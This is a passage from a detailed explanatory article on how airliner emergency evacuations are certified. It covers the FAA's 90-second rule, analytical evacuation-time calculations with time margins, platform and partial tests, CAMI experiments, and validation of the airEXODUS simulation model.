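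In a fire, the extra distance can matter more. A passenger seated halfway between two exits may reach one, find it blocked, and have to go back past their own seat, through smoke, to reach the other. The 90-second limit doesn't measure this danger. A live demonstration would probably not have revealed it either, since the cabin would have been free of smoke and the queues just as long. The dispute therefore supports having separate rules on cabin layout more than it supports preferring demonstrations to analysis.

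The unions' complaint about procedure applies more directly to analysis. A regional office was able to approve the closure of two exits by reviewing documents, and the decision received little outside scrutiny until Congress held its hearing. A demonstration with hundreds of volunteers is much harder to hold unnoticed, and anyone can understand the result.

The current circular partly addresses the objection about distance. The calculated evacuation time isn't enough on its own, and the manufacturer should also document how evenly the exits are spread in relation to the passengers. If the wing or an engine prevents even spacing, the analysis should discuss what compensates for the uneven spacing.

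### The arguments of manufacturers and unions

Manufacturers told the Office of Technology Assessment that the risk of serious injury, not the cost of the tests, led them to look for alternatives. Their claim about cost is credible, because $2 million for testing is very little compared with the cost of developing an airliner. But a failed demonstration can also delay approval or reduce the number of seats a manufacturer can sell. An analysis carries less of that risk because the manufacturer knows the result before submitting it.

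They also argued that analysis is more reliable. Staff at Douglas Aircraft, the part of McDonnell Douglas that built the MD-11, considered their model more credible than a full-scale demonstration because a demonstration's outcome depends on many human factors. The Office of Technology Assessment cited the failed MD-11 demonstrations of October 1991 as an example of what such models miss. The models estimate how fast people leave under ideal conditions, but the volunteers in those demonstrations faced a pitch-black hangar and a poorly coordinated crew.

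Douglas could reasonably answer that those conditions were unusual and revealed little about the aircraft. Removing such chance conditions helps when comparing designs, but human factors are a large part of what the test should measure if the aim is to find out whether a real crew can empty a real cabin.

Industry representatives claimed that their analytical methods were valid and that demonstrations with volunteers were no longer necessary. Outsiders had few ways to check these claims. When the Office of Technology Assessment tried to analyze the models' figures statistically, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas supplied incomplete data.

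The Office of Technology Assessment shared the flight attendants' fear of losing information about crews. It thought that learning how attendants can best direct passengers would be difficult without full-scale demonstrations. The FAA's insistence on procedures that have already succeeded addresses this concern well for a derivative with a familiar layout and crew. But it produces little knowledge about new procedures, and no one can tell from a record of what worked in 1987 whether something else would have worked better. Platform tests address the concern more fully because they still involve a crew and a full cabin.

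In January 1993, the Air Line Pilots Association complained about the lack of injury rates for the options between full-scale demonstration and analysis, but some evidence already existed. McDonnell Douglas had finished its platform tests of the MD-11 the month before, and its whole test program had caused only four minor injuries. One program can't establish an injury rate, but the result suggests that much of the danger comes from the slides and that a manufacturer can avoid it without giving up live tests.

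Pilots had also criticized the demonstrations themselves. At the 1985 conference, a representative of the international pilots' federation presented a paper on evacuation, which the Office of Technology Assessment later cited to support the point that demonstrations are too optimistic. An analysis based on demonstrations would be too optimistic as well, so the criticism applies to both methods.

### The FAA's proposal of June 2026

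On June 26, 2026, the FAA published a proposal, "Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization", meant to make certification faster and cheaper and to bring American standards closer to European ones (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*, Reuters). The FAA expects it to reduce manufacturers' need for exemptions and special conditions while maintaining or increasing safety.

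The proposal appears to leave section 25.803 and Appendix J unchanged. The best evidence is the accompanying draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Cabin Interiors Crashworthiness Handbook*. The draft covers new amendments to the rules on exit arrangement, slides, exit markings, emergency lighting and exit access, but none to section 25.803 or Appendix J. This omission is not conclusive, because the handbook also omits the 2004 amendment to Appendix J. AVweb's summary of the proposal, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, does not mention a change to the 90-second rule either.

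The FAA has not yet adopted the proposal. Comments were originally due by August 25, but the FAA (2026) extended the deadline at commenters' request. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on September 15, gives the new deadline as September 24 and lists no final rule.

The proposed changes closest to evacuation certification concern private aircraft and airliners with few passengers. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from a trade association for aviation businesses, advised members to review the provisions on cabin layout and access to exits. An aircraft would count as low-occupancy if it had no more than 19 passenger seats, or no more than a third of its approved maximum, with further limits for each deck and each zone between exits. The rules would set conditions for deactivating exits on such aircraft.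 The case for closing an exit is much stronger with a cabin at most one-third full than it was for the 747.

A new section 25.823, "Emergency evacuation and flammability", would cover access to Type III and Type IV exits on these aircraft. For this section, the FAA declined to copy one of the European provisions, partly because "the conditions for a demonstration are necessarily non-hazardous". The agency wrote that a clear path to the exit can matter much more in a cabin that is tilted, broken or full of smoke than in a demonstration.

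## Calculating an evacuation time from earlier tests

Once the FAA agrees to consider an analysis, the manufacturer calculates how long people would take to leave through each exit in use. The longest of these times is the predicted evacuation time for the whole aircraft.

The method dates to 1982, when Boeing gave the FAA a timeline of an evacuation, from preparing an exit to the last person reaching the ground. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, the times for each stage came from tests that FAA staff had witnessed or that anyone could verify on film. Douglas Aircraft adopted a similar approach. The FAA's 1989 circular listed the delays to consider but gave no formula. Its 2012 circular, which the FAA listed as active in October 2025, gives a formula and a minimum time margin.

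### Collecting data and showing similarity

The manufacturer first builds a database of times from earlier tests, mainly successful full-scale demonstrations. For each entry, the FAA wants at least the aircraft model, the date, the exit and the regulation that applied. The manufacturer also has to record when each event happened, such as when the first person reached the ground, and not only the intervals between events, because an engineer can check an event directly against the film.

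Data from failed demonstrations need more care. The manufacturer has to make sure that the failure did not distort the figures and that its causes are not present in the new cabin. But relying mainly on successes can also bias the data, because aircraft that passed probably had faster exits on average than aircraft that failed.

The manufacturer must adjust for unusual events and document the adjustments. The FAA's examples are a person who jumps before the slide is fully inflated and a slide that deflates during the test. Correcting for the early jump would increase the preparation time, while correcting for the deflated slide would increase the flow rate, so an adjustment can make the calculated evacuation time longer or shorter.

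To measure a flow rate, an analyst picks a fixed point on the film, such as the doorway, and records when the first and last people pass it. The rate is the number of people minus one, divided by the time between the first and last person. If 80 people pass in 67 seconds, there are 79 intervals, and the rate is 70.7 people per minute.

If a manufacturer has several rates for an exit, it may average them after converting each one to seconds per person. The simple average of 70.8 and 52.0 people per minute is 61.4, but averaging the corresponding intervals gives about one second per person, or 60 people per minute. Averaging the intervals gives slower rates a little more weight.

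The manufacturer then has to show that the old figures apply to the new aircraft. Part of the justification for reusing flow rates is an FAA study of past demonstrations, which the agency cited in its 1989 circular. The study found that, with rare exceptions, people left at similar rates through exits of the same type. Seat pitch and aisle width made no significant difference if the cabin met the minimum requirements.

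The 1989 circular also called for at least five flow rates for each type of exit, or three if they came from the same model, and for a comparison with a demonstrated aircraft that had the same number and types of exits. The 2012 circular has neither condition. Manufacturers can now combine data from different aircraft more freely, which makes the FAA's judgment of similarity more important.

Critics of the working group's 1995 draft, which contained almost the same method, thought it gave too little guidance for this judgment. In comments that the FAA published among the committee's papers, the Air Line Pilots Association complained that the draft allowed data from "only vaguely related aircraft", and the Association of Flight Attendants objected that it did not define terms such as "similar cabin configuration". The working group conceded that some wording was open to interpretation, but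 argued that the draft as a whole gave the FAA an adequate basis for deciding each case. The 2012 circular still has no general definition of "similar".

### Assigning people to exits

Next, the manufacturer decides how many people, including crew, will use each exit and marks the division on a plan of the cabin. If the two exits of a pair differ in position or performance, the analysis should use the more critical one. An analysis is stricter than a demonstration in this respect, because the FAA declined to require demonstrations to use the slowest combination of exits.

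The way passengers are divided among the exits has to be consistent with where they sit and with the past performance of the same or similar exits. Under the 1989 circular, a manufacturer was expected to hold a new demonstration if it assigned more people to an exit than anyone had demonstrated for that exit type. The FAA has since dropped that condition.

The calculation assumes that the crew can carry out every assignment of passengers to exits, so without these constraints an analyst could move people on paper from a slow exit to a fast one until the aircraft passed. The easiest way would be to assume that passengers walk past one working exit to reach another, which the FAA calls bypass.

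The FAA's limit on bypass closes most of this loophole. It requires a precedent with the same type of exit, the same number of aisles, and matching crew training and methods of directing passengers. In a cabin with two aisles, walking past an exit along the far aisle also counts as bypass. The 1995 draft required only that the bypass had happened in a full-scale demonstration.

Similar limits apply to the attendants' movements. The manufacturer has to cite test data showing that attendants can reach their posts. It should not propose a procedure in which an attendant walks past an exit to get there, unless that exit is right beside the attendant's seat.

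### The time at each exit

The FAA's formula for the total time at one exit is:

T = P + (n − 1) × a

P is the exit preparation time in seconds, n is the number of people assigned to the exit, and a is the average interval between consecutive people. The first person reaches the ground at the end of the preparation time, so n − 1 intervals remain.

The exit preparation time has five parts:

- the time an attendant or passenger takes to react to the start signal
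- the time needed to open the exit
- the time until the slide or other assist means is ready for use
- the first person's hesitation
- the first person's journey to the ground

An inflatable slide is ready when it is fully extended and rigid enough to carry people safely, even if its end is not yet touching the ground. Hesitation is the time from that moment until the first person starts moving down the slide. It may be only the time needed to respond to an attendant's command, or it may also include reluctance to jump.

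Some overwing exits don't follow this sequence, because opening the exit may trigger the slide with a slight delay, and the first person can be out on the wing before the slide is ready. Depending on the available data, the analyst may have to calculate from the moment the first person reaches the ground.

If an exit has not changed since its demonstration, the manufacturer can use the preparation time measured then. If one component is new, the manufacturer can time the whole new system or add up the times for its separate parts, using component tests to fill gaps in the data.

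An error in the flow rate is usually more serious than an error in the time a door takes to open. If 64 people use an exit, an extra tenth of a second per person adds 6.3 seconds to the total, while an extra second of preparation adds only one second.

### An example with Boeing 757-200 data

The FAA's circular includes data for three doors from the certification demonstration of the Boeing 757-200, a single-aisle airliner. Doors are numbered from front to back, and L means the left side. The table applies the formula to those data. The numbers of people are invented, and in this example the three doors are the only exits in use.

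| Door | Preparation (s) | Interval per person (s) | People | Total time (s) | Time left before 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1L | 8.1 | 0.847 | 80 | 75.0 | 15.0 |
| 2L | 11.8 | 0.873 | 80 | 80.8 | 9.2 |
| 4L | 10.0 | 1.154 | 64 | 82.7 | 7.3 |

For door 4L, the calculation is 10.0 + 63 × 1.154 = 82.7 seconds. This door is the slowest even though the fewest people use it, because each person takes about a third longer than at the other two doors. The predicted evacuation time for all 224 people is therefore 82.7 seconds.

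### The time margin

A result under 90 seconds was enough for the 1995 draft to state that the analysis "has shown" that the aircraft can be evacuated in time. The 2012 circular states only that the analysis "indicates" this, and adds that the manufacturer should demonstrate that the analysis is conservative. The usual way is to calculate the time margin, the sum of the seconds left at all the exits used:

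Time margin = Σ (90 − T)

The margin should be at least 9 seconds. In the example it is 15.0 + 9.2 + 7.3 = 31.5 seconds, more than three times the requirement.

This looks comfortable, but small changes at door 4L can use up nearly all of that door's time or make it fail.

| Change at door 4L | Time at 4L (s) | Time margin (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None: 64 people, average flow | 82.7 | 31.5 |
| 64 people, flow 10% slower | 90.8 | 23.4 |
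| 70 people, average flow | 89.6 | 24.6 |

With the slower flow, the aircraft fails, although the sum is well above 9 seconds. The separate requirement that every exit finish within 90 seconds would reveal this failure if the data included the slower rate. With 70 people at 4L, the aircraft meets both requirements, but that door finishes less than half a second before the limit. One more person, or a flow half a percent slower, would make it exceed 90 seconds.

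The sum hides the weak door because it counts a second at every exit equally, while the aircraft's evacuation time depends on the slowest exit. Door 1L's spare 15 seconds help someone waiting at 4L only if an attendant sends people forward early enough.

Adding the margins makes some sense because attendants can redirect people between exits. If they sent four of the 70 people at 4L to 2L, both doors would finish at around 85 seconds, so the spare time at 2L would serve as a reserve for 4L. The FAA acknowledges that this way of showing conservatism depends on a crew that can balance the exits. The sum is therefore least reliable when the crew fails to do so, which is also when a margin matters most.

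The requirement also becomes weaker as the number of exits rises. The required 9 seconds averages 3 seconds per exit for three exits, but barely more than 1 second for eight. One exit with 9 seconds to spare could satisfy the requirement even if the others had no margin. The unofficial door times from the A380 demonstration give a total margin of 120 seconds, with at least 12 seconds at every exit, so 9 seconds would be a very low standard for an aircraft of that size.

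The FAA chose 9 seconds because it is 10 percent of the limit, and wrote that the figure was based on "the demonstrated capability of today's transport category airplanes". The same justification appears in the 1995 draft. Neither document includes a calculation of how likely an aircraft with a 9-second margin is to pass a demonstration.

The MD-11's platform test in December 1992 shows how far the summed margin can exceed the margin at the slowest exit. McDonnell Douglas had proposed a limit of 62 seconds because people did not use slides. *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* reports that the evacuation took 56 seconds and the summed margin was 51 seconds, of which the slowest exit contributed only 6. The required margin, scaled to 10 percent of the shorter limit, was 6.2 seconds. The summed margin was about eight times the requirement, but the slowest exit's margin alone would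 have fallen just short of it.

### The alternative check

A manufacturer can repeat the calculation with slower flow rates and longer preparation times instead of adding up the margins. The FAA suggests changing each average by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the earlier results varied. This slows the calculated evacuation through every exit at once, and spare time at one exit cannot make up for a failure at another.

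Suppose, again with invented figures, that earlier tests had a standard deviation of 4 people per minute for flow and 1 second for preparation. Door 4L would then take 89.8 seconds with 64 people and 97.3 seconds with 70. The aircraft would barely pass with 64 people and clearly fail with 70, but it would pass in both cases using the summed margin.

The alternative check is better at finding a weak exit, but it is optional, so a manufacturer whose aircraft would fail it can use the sum instead. One standard deviation is also not a very severe test. If flow rates followed a normal distribution, about one exit in six would be even slower.

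If the standard deviation is large, the manufacturer may instead use the slowest recorded rate or the longest recorded preparation time, which can be more lenient. For example, if the only two earlier rates are 50 and 70 people per minute, one standard deviation below the average is 46 people per minute, but the slowest recorded rate is 50. The manufacturer can therefore use a faster rate even though widely scattered results call for more caution.

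### Are average rates conservative?

The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a passenger group, called average flow rates "plainly non-conservative" when it opposed the 1995 draft. It argued that many exits will be slower than the average. The working group replied that using averages followed historical precedent and existing FAA practice, which explains the choice but does not show that averages are conservative.

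The draft cited the use of average rates, rather than the best rate from earlier demonstrations, as an example of a conservative assumption. Being more cautious than the best rate is a low standard. The 2012 circular omits the example but still permits averages. Either the time margin or the alternative check protects against optimistic averages, but only the alternative check tests each exit separately.

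The A380's door times show roughly how far an average can be off. All eight doors were Type A exits, but the average interval per person ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 11 percent. Applying the average of all eight to each door would have predicted 93 seconds for M4, which is over the limit, but M4 took 77. The prediction for U2 would have been 67 seconds, and it took 75. These are rough figures from outside videos, but they suggest the 10 percent slowdown in the 757 example is well within the normal range.

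Averages can also overestimate evacuation time. If few people were waiting at a door during a test, its measured rate was low because people arrived slowly, and applying that rate to a busy door would make the calculated time too long. To tell which error is more likely, an analyst has to check whether the door had a steady queue during the original test.

The crew also affects the rate. Galea, Blake and Lawrence (2005), in *Report on the Testing and Systematic Evaluation of the airEXODUS Aircraft Evacuation*, tested a computer model for the British regulator. They grouped data on how long passengers took to get through an exit according to the exit's type and how well its cabin crew had performed. The FAA's formula has only one average interval for each exit, so a rate achieved by an assertive attendant may be too optimistic for a door with a less assertive one. Requiring similar attendant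 duties and training reduces this risk but can't ensure that every crew performs equally well.

### Are the doors independent?

The formula treats each door separately, as if a queue at one had no effect on another. In a cabin, people heading for different doors may share an aisle, and a queue can block people trying to get past it. The seat limits already account for one such effect, since two Type III exits close together permit fewer seats than two far apart.

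The formula also assumes that people reach the door as fast as they can leave through it. If a narrow passage holds them back, the door goes unused while the calculation still includes people leaving through it. The formula can't reveal this problem, which the FAA deals with mainly through the evidence it requires about the cabin layout.

Another difficulty is that an evacuation meets the time limit only if everyone at every door gets out in time. Suppose each door has a 90 percent chance of finishing within the limit, and delays at one door are unrelated to delays at the others. The chance that all the doors finish in time is then 73 percent with three doors and 43 percent with eight. An analysis based on averages may therefore underestimate how long the last door takes to finish, even if its average for each door is correct.

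In practice, delays at different doors are probably related. Attendants can send people away from a door that has fallen behind, which makes a late finish less likely. But a poorly coordinated crew can slow every door at once, as may have happened in the MD-11 demonstrations of October 1991. The required margin is 9 seconds in either case.

### Does the crew send people to the right door?

The calculation is very sensitive to how many people use each exit. In the original 757 example, if seven of the 224 people on board (3 percent) went to door 4L instead of 2L as planned, door 4L would take 90.8 seconds and the aircraft would fail.

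The Association of Flight Attendants considered this the main weakness of the method. It argued that managing passenger flow should be "the mortar that binds the evacuation analysis together", and that the draft wrongly assumed an aircraft meeting each minimum requirement would perform well as a whole. The working group answered that the FAA would have test data on the crew as well as the equipment, and that the model handled the stages of an evacuation one after another but not in isolation.

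A manufacturer has to support its claim that the crew will balance the exits by showing that a similar arrangement has already worked. The limit on bypass also rules out the least plausible assignments of passengers to exits. However, once the FAA has accepted an assignment, the calculation treats it as certain. Neither the formula nor the summed margin includes a penalty for people who go to the wrong door. The alternative check assumes a slower flow and a longer preparation, but the same number of people at each exit.

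A manufacturer could test this assumption by reassigning a few people to the slowest exit and repeating the calculation. The circular does not include this check, though an FAA engineer could run it in minutes with the manufacturer's figures.

One organization that opposed the 1995 draft wanted to test the whole method during a period in which manufacturers would both calculate an evacuation time and hold a full-scale demonstration. The working group replied by repeating its case for relying on many earlier tests. It did not address how closely the calculated times would match the measured ones, which the proposal was meant to test.

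## Testing parts of the evacuation separately

The calculation needs a preparation time and a flow rate for every exit, but old demonstrations can't provide these for a door or slide that wasn't used in one. Manufacturers fill these gaps with component tests, which time one part of the system, and partial evacuations, in which a smaller group leaves through one or two doors. They can also run a platform test, without slides, to find out whether the crew can manage a full cabin. The FAA accepts such data if the manufacturer shows that the test conditions were appropriate, which often means the conditions in Appendix J.

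### Doors, slides and hesitation

A separate test can reliably measure any quantity that the rest of the evacuation doesn't affect, such as the time a slide takes to inflate. Hesitation in the doorway, however, depends on how steep the slide looks, how well people can see it and what the attendant is shouting. Each person's delay is small, but everyone behind has to wait for it. If better lighting saves each of 58 people a twentieth of a second, the last one gets out about three seconds sooner. A test in a bright room could miss that improvement, or miss that a new slide makes people hesitate longer.

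The rate at which people use a slide falls somewhere between these cases. Each slide model must pass its own approval tests, under conditions very similar to those of Appendix J. The FAA lets a manufacturer reuse these results if they clearly match what a test for the aircraft would produce. Otherwise, it may want more testing. Christian Kurz, an engineer at the maintenance company Lufthansa Technik, told Runway Girl Network that a new slide for the Airbus A320 had to average at least 70 people per minute, or one every 0.86 seconds, over all its test runs. The slide's rate does not show whether people can get through the aisle to the door that quickly.

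### The MD-11 certification of December 1992

After both demonstrations in October 1991 failed, McDonnell Douglas still wanted approval for 410 seats on the MD-11. According to its staff, California's workplace safety agency had ruled out another attempt with slides in total darkness. The rules still required the "dark of night", so the company could not brighten the hangar and instead dropped the slides from the test.

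People leave faster onto a platform than down a slide, so getting everyone out in 90 seconds would have proved little. The company needed a platform time equivalent to 90 seconds with slides. According to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, the company measured the average opening times of doors with and without slides. It then ran ten tests with 100 people each to find out how fast people went through Type A and Type I doors without slides. From the results, it proposed a limit of 62 seconds.

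The published account does not include the measured rates, but the formula for the time at one exit shows how such a conversion can work. Let P be the preparation time with a slide and a the interval between people, and let P′ and a′ be the same quantities without a slide. The number of intervals that fit into 90 seconds with a slide is (90 − P)/a. The same number of people would need this long on a platform:

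T′ = P′ + (90 − P) × a′/a

In an invented example, preparation takes 12 seconds with a slide and 6 without, and the interval on a platform is 72 percent of the interval on a slide. The equivalent limit is then 6 + 78 × 0.72, or about 62 seconds. The limit is sensitive to the ratio of the two intervals. At 68 percent it would be about 59 seconds, and at 76 percent about 65.

Before the final test, the company held three evacuations with different procedures and flight attendant positions. Its staff concluded that nine attendants, the minimum the FAA required, could manage the cabin as well as ten. Otherwise, airlines would have had to carry a tenth attendant on every flight. Such trials are hard to justify with slides, because at past injury rates three evacuations of a full MD-11 would have injured about 60 to 80 people.

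McDonnell Douglas made its new attempt on December 11 and 12, 1992. The evacuation took 56 seconds, and the summed time margin of 51 seconds easily met the requirement. Past experience had suggested one or two fractures, but the whole test program caused only the four minor injuries. The FAA accepted the result.

With the invented figures above, 56 seconds on platforms corresponds to about 81 seconds with slides, so the conversion could have been somewhat wrong without changing the outcome. The test is good evidence that nine attendants could empty the cabin through those doors. The claim that the aircraft would also have passed with its slides depends on the conversion, which the test could not check because it used no slides.

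### What platforms hide

The MD-11 test was one reason CAMI began comparing platforms with slides. *Motivation and Egress Route Affect Simulated Emergency Aircraft Evacuations* (Koenig, 1996) describes the first experiment. Groups of about 60 people, 239 in all, left a mock-up of a Boeing 737 cabin. In some trials they used a slide, and in others a platform at the height of the door sill on the opposite side. They got out much faster onto the platform. Many people paused before making the small leap onto the slide. CAMI's researchers concluded that such platforms "do not model escape slides very well".

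If the difference were constant, a manufacturer could allow for it, as McDonnell Douglas did. CAMI promised some groups $50 for each person among the fastest quarter. The reward cut the average time per person on the slide from 1.25 seconds to 0.67 seconds, and had a similar effect on the platform. A conversion may therefore hold whether people are more or less eager to get out, provided that the slide and platform rates come from equally eager groups. Comparing groups that were not equally eager could introduce a bigger error than the change of equipment.

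*Aircraft Evacuations onto Escape Slides and Platforms II* (McLean, George and colleagues, 1999) reports a second experiment, with exit openings 72, 60 and 48 inches high. The lowest is the minimum for a Type I exit. Lower openings slowed people down on the slide, because they had to stoop before jumping, but made no significant difference on the platform. A conversion from platform times to slide times based on a tall door would therefore predict too short a time for a low one.

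The evidence for this is suggestive. The test of whether the effect of height depended on the way out narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.062). The researchers had also stopped after five of the six planned groups because several people had been injured. Still, McLean and colleagues had a plausible mechanism, and they advised caution about using special apparatus to show that an aircraft complies with the rules.

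Platforms also move the bottleneck. In the first experiment, theatrical smoke slowed people leaving onto the platform but not those using the slide. Koenig explains that people were already queuing for the slide, so reaching the door a little later did not delay their exit. Because people leave through the doors faster in a platform test, they must also move through the aisles faster to keep the doors in full use, and attendants probably have less time to notice a short queue and send people to it. In that respect, a platform test may be more demanding than a demonstration with slides, although it is easier for the attendant at the door, who is unlikely to face anyone afraid to jump.

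Some problems appear only when a crowd uses the slides, such as the bent barrier on the A380's overwing slide. Inflating that slide on its own would not have revealed the weakness, and a platform test would not have included slides. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a serious gap because slides strongly affect an evacuation and manufacturers have often changed slide designs.

### Untrained and practiced participants

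Appendix J calls for inexperienced passengers, which makes every trial expensive because each one needs a new group. One suggestion for reducing injuries was to use trained "professional" participants instead. They would know how to jump onto a slide, but they would also know where the doors were, so a test with them would be of little use for finding out whether cabin lighting or markings that people can feel in the dark help passengers find an exit.

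Practiced participants are more useful for comparing two pieces of equipment. CAMI has used two methods. In the first, people repeat the drill until their times stop improving significantly, and then researchers change the equipment. This removes the effect of learning, but the results show how experts perform. In the second, each group tries all the equipment, in an order that differs from group to group.

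CAMI's smoke trials show why the order matters. Every group did its trials in clear air first, then in smoke. By the smoke trials, people had practiced on the slide, and they left slightly faster than they had in clear air. The gain from practice hid any delay the smoke caused.

A Latin square prevents this kind of error. It is a grid in which each condition occurs once in every row and once in every column. Here is one for four slide designs, W to Z:

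| Group | 1st trial | 2nd trial | 3rd trial | 4th trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

CAMI used a Latin square to compare four seat layouts beside a Type III exit, sending four groups, 131 people in all, through every layout. Each layout was tried once by a group of beginners and once each by groups with one, two and three previous trials. In this particular square, each layout also came directly after every other layout once, so none always benefited from following an easy one.

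Suppose beginners need 50 seconds with an old evacuation slide and 47 with a new one, and practice takes 4 seconds off a person's second trial. If everyone uses the old slide first, the times are 50 and 43 seconds, and the new slide looks 7 seconds faster. If half the people start with the new slide, the averages are 48 seconds for the old and 45 for the new, which gives the true difference of 3 seconds.

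The averages are still 2 seconds too fast for beginners. A Latin square therefore measures how much better one slide is than another, and the engineer has to apply that difference to a slide whose performance with untrained people is already known. The method also assumes that practice helps equally on both slides. If the new slide is better mainly because it frightens people less, its advantage may shrink as they get used to jumping. The FAA may want the comparison done under Appendix J conditions, unless other tests have shown that people will jump onto the new slide in the dark with little hesitation.

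### Recent partial tests

Lufthansa Technik and the slide manufacturer EAM Worldwide used a combination of these methods to raise the A320's limit from 180 seats to 186 without enlarging the doors. Their new slide is straighter, bounces less and is better lit than the original. Kurz told Runway Girl Network that EASA required live tests in darkness but accepted a cabin mock-up in Berlin instead of an aircraft.

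Inexperienced people first left through the standard exit with a standard slide and then through the new arrangement, which also included changes to the cabin near the door. The new arrangement was significantly faster. Many more people then used the new exit so that the company could measure a flow rate. Finally, engineers used that rate to calculate the evacuation of the whole cabin and found that all 186 passengers would get out within 90 seconds with enough margin. Kurz gave no times or group sizes and did not say whether the same people used both exits. If they did, and always in that order, practice accounts for some of the improvement. The flow rate matters more than this comparison because the final calculation used it.

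Partial tests can support later approvals too. Airbus told Runway Girl Network that it could justify 195 seats on the A320 with the original A320 demonstration and tests it had already done on improved exits (*Real life evacuation not needed for 195-seat A320 approval*).

More numbers are public for the Airbus A350. Airlines can fit single-lane slides at its first and third doors, which then count as Type C exits, and Airbus had no data for that combination. A blog post, *a350 partial evacuation tests were done* (2014), summarizes a magazine article about the tests Airbus ran in a dark hangar in Toulouse on April 11, 2014. Airbus split 200 employees aged 18 to 60 into two groups, and each group tested one of the doors. Two Air France attendants had to find the working exit by trying the doors on both sides, only one of which would open. Nobody was injured. If the groups were equal, about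 100 people used each door, nearly twice the Type C rating of 55 and probably enough to keep a steady queue. According to the post, the authorities validated the result, but Aviation Week's *Airbus Says A350 Passes Partial Evacuation Test* reported that Airbus was still waiting for the details of EASA's analysis.

A test of one exit can also leave out the people who would find it hardest to use. Airbus wanted to seat more people per overwing exit on a version of the A321neo, whose Type III exits have taller openings and power-assisted doors. EASA's *Equivalent Safety Finding on Emergency exits* required Airbus to time the doors and slides, show a statistically significant improvement over a standard Type III exit, and hold partial evacuations or a full demonstration under Appendix J conditions. The FAA objected to using the standard Type III exit as the comparison. Its research had found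 that age and girth strongly affect how people get through a Type III exit, and it thought Airbus should have to match the larger Type II exit, which has a lower step.

In its published response to comments, EASA said that past projects had not considered age, sex and size in this way and that Appendix J already set the test conditions. It did lower the maximum number of seats Airbus could get approved, however well the exits performed, from 40 to 39 for a single pair of exits and from 75 to 73 for two pairs. Transport Canada pointed out that a summed time margin could come entirely from other exits. EASA accepted this and required the tests to include individual margins, which addresses the main weakness of using a sum.

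An applicant wanted more than 110 seats per pair of Type A exits on a twin-aisle aircraft, in return for better-lit slides and a third crew member at each pair. EASA's *Type A+ Emergency Exits* (2019) proposed allowing up to 120 seats if tests could identify how much the crew and the equipment contributed to the improvement, individually or in combination. The improvement also had to hold in any light, since extra lamps on a slide help little in daylight. Doors in the middle of the cabin would need separate attention because three streams of passengers feed them, instead of two at the end doors. EASA still expected whole-aircraft evacuation tests to confirm that the crew's new procedures worked.

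## Using computer simulation to predict an evacuation

A computer simulation can use the same test data as the calculation by exit, but it follows each person separately. In an agent-based model, every simulated passenger has their own walking speed, response time and choice of exit, and moves step by step through a plan of the cabin. The model can therefore include a slow passenger blocking an aisle and a queue for one door delaying people heading for another, both of which the calculation by exit leaves out.

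The program draws some of the passengers' characteristics at random, so each run gives a slightly different evacuation time. An engineer who repeats the run a thousand times gets a distribution of times, which shows a typical time and how often the simulated evacuation takes more than 90 seconds.

The FAA wrote a similar simulation in the early 1970s and averaged 20 runs for each scenario. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Research and Technologies for Evacuation Systems* (1993), its results generally agreed well with demonstrations of wide-body aircraft. However, it predicted 84 seconds for a Boeing 747 with 527 passengers, and the demonstration took less than 67. The FAA attributed the difference to the motivation of the passengers and crew. Boeing abandoned its own simulation in the 1980s because it had too little data to support one and considered its existing calculations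 reliable.

### How airEXODUS works

The Fire Safety Engineering Group at the University of Greenwich in London, led by Edwin Galea, developed a model called airEXODUS. Galea and colleagues describe how it works in their 2005 report for the British regulator.

The program covers a plan of the cabin with a grid of points, typically half a meter apart. Each point has room for one person, and links between the points define where people can walk. The program then creates passengers in the age and sex mix that Appendix J requires and gives each one 21 attributes. In the 2005 tests, the passengers' response times ranged from almost zero to 8 seconds, and their fast walking speeds from 0.52 to 1.20 meters per second.

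At each step, a passenger moves to the most suitable free point nearby or waits for one. Passengers can overtake and sidestep each other. They head for the nearest exit, the most familiar one or one the user assigned. The program can also represent smoke, toxic gases and people climbing over seats. Galea and colleagues left these out to match the conditions of a demonstration, and made the passengers patient enough to wait in any queue.

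The most important input is the delay at the door, which is the time each passenger takes to hesitate and pass through. Each exit becomes available after a set time, and the program then draws each passenger's delay from a distribution based on films of earlier demonstrations. The group timed 2,078 passengers at 20 Type A exits with assertive attendants, who shouted continuously and used physical contact to keep people moving. Delays ranged from about 0.2 to 4.7 seconds. Most people jumped quickly, but a sizable number took much longer, typically because they sat down first. With unassertive attendants, the fastest passengers were just as fast, but more people were slow.

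The output includes the total evacuation time, each passenger's evacuation time and the flow rate at each exit. It also shows whether people finished using all the exits at about the same time. If they did, and the evacuation took 95 seconds, the aircraft's design is probably too slow. If some exits were idle while people queued at others, better crew procedures may be enough.

### Tests against past demonstrations

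Galea and colleagues compared the model with six demonstrations, using confidential data from Boeing and Airbus. They did not name the aircraft. For each aircraft, they ran two sets of 1,000 simulations, one with the door timings from its own demonstration and one with pooled timings from many demonstrations. The table gives the seconds until the last passenger left the cabin. Sliding to the ground would usually add one or two seconds.

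| Aircraft | Demonstration | Simulated average, own timings | Simulated average, pooled timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-body, 255 passengers | 83.7 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| Wide-body, 285 passengers | 72.6 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| Wide-body, 351 passengers | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| Wide-body, 440 passengers | 74.4 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| First narrow-body | 64.1 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| Second narrow-body | 78.5 | 73.0 | 69.4 |

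The average error was 3.8 seconds with the aircraft's own timings and 3.1 seconds with the pooled ones. The report gives 2.8 seconds for the pooled timings, but it lists the error for the 440-passenger aircraft as 2.1 seconds when the difference is 3.5.

These errors are small, but so are the differences between the demonstrations. Guessing the average of the six demonstrations, 74.2 seconds, for every aircraft would give an average error of 4.7 seconds. That guess requires knowing the results in advance, but it shows that an error of 3 or 4 seconds is only moderately impressive. The model also ranked the four wide-body aircraft in the right order with both sets of timings, which is better evidence for it.

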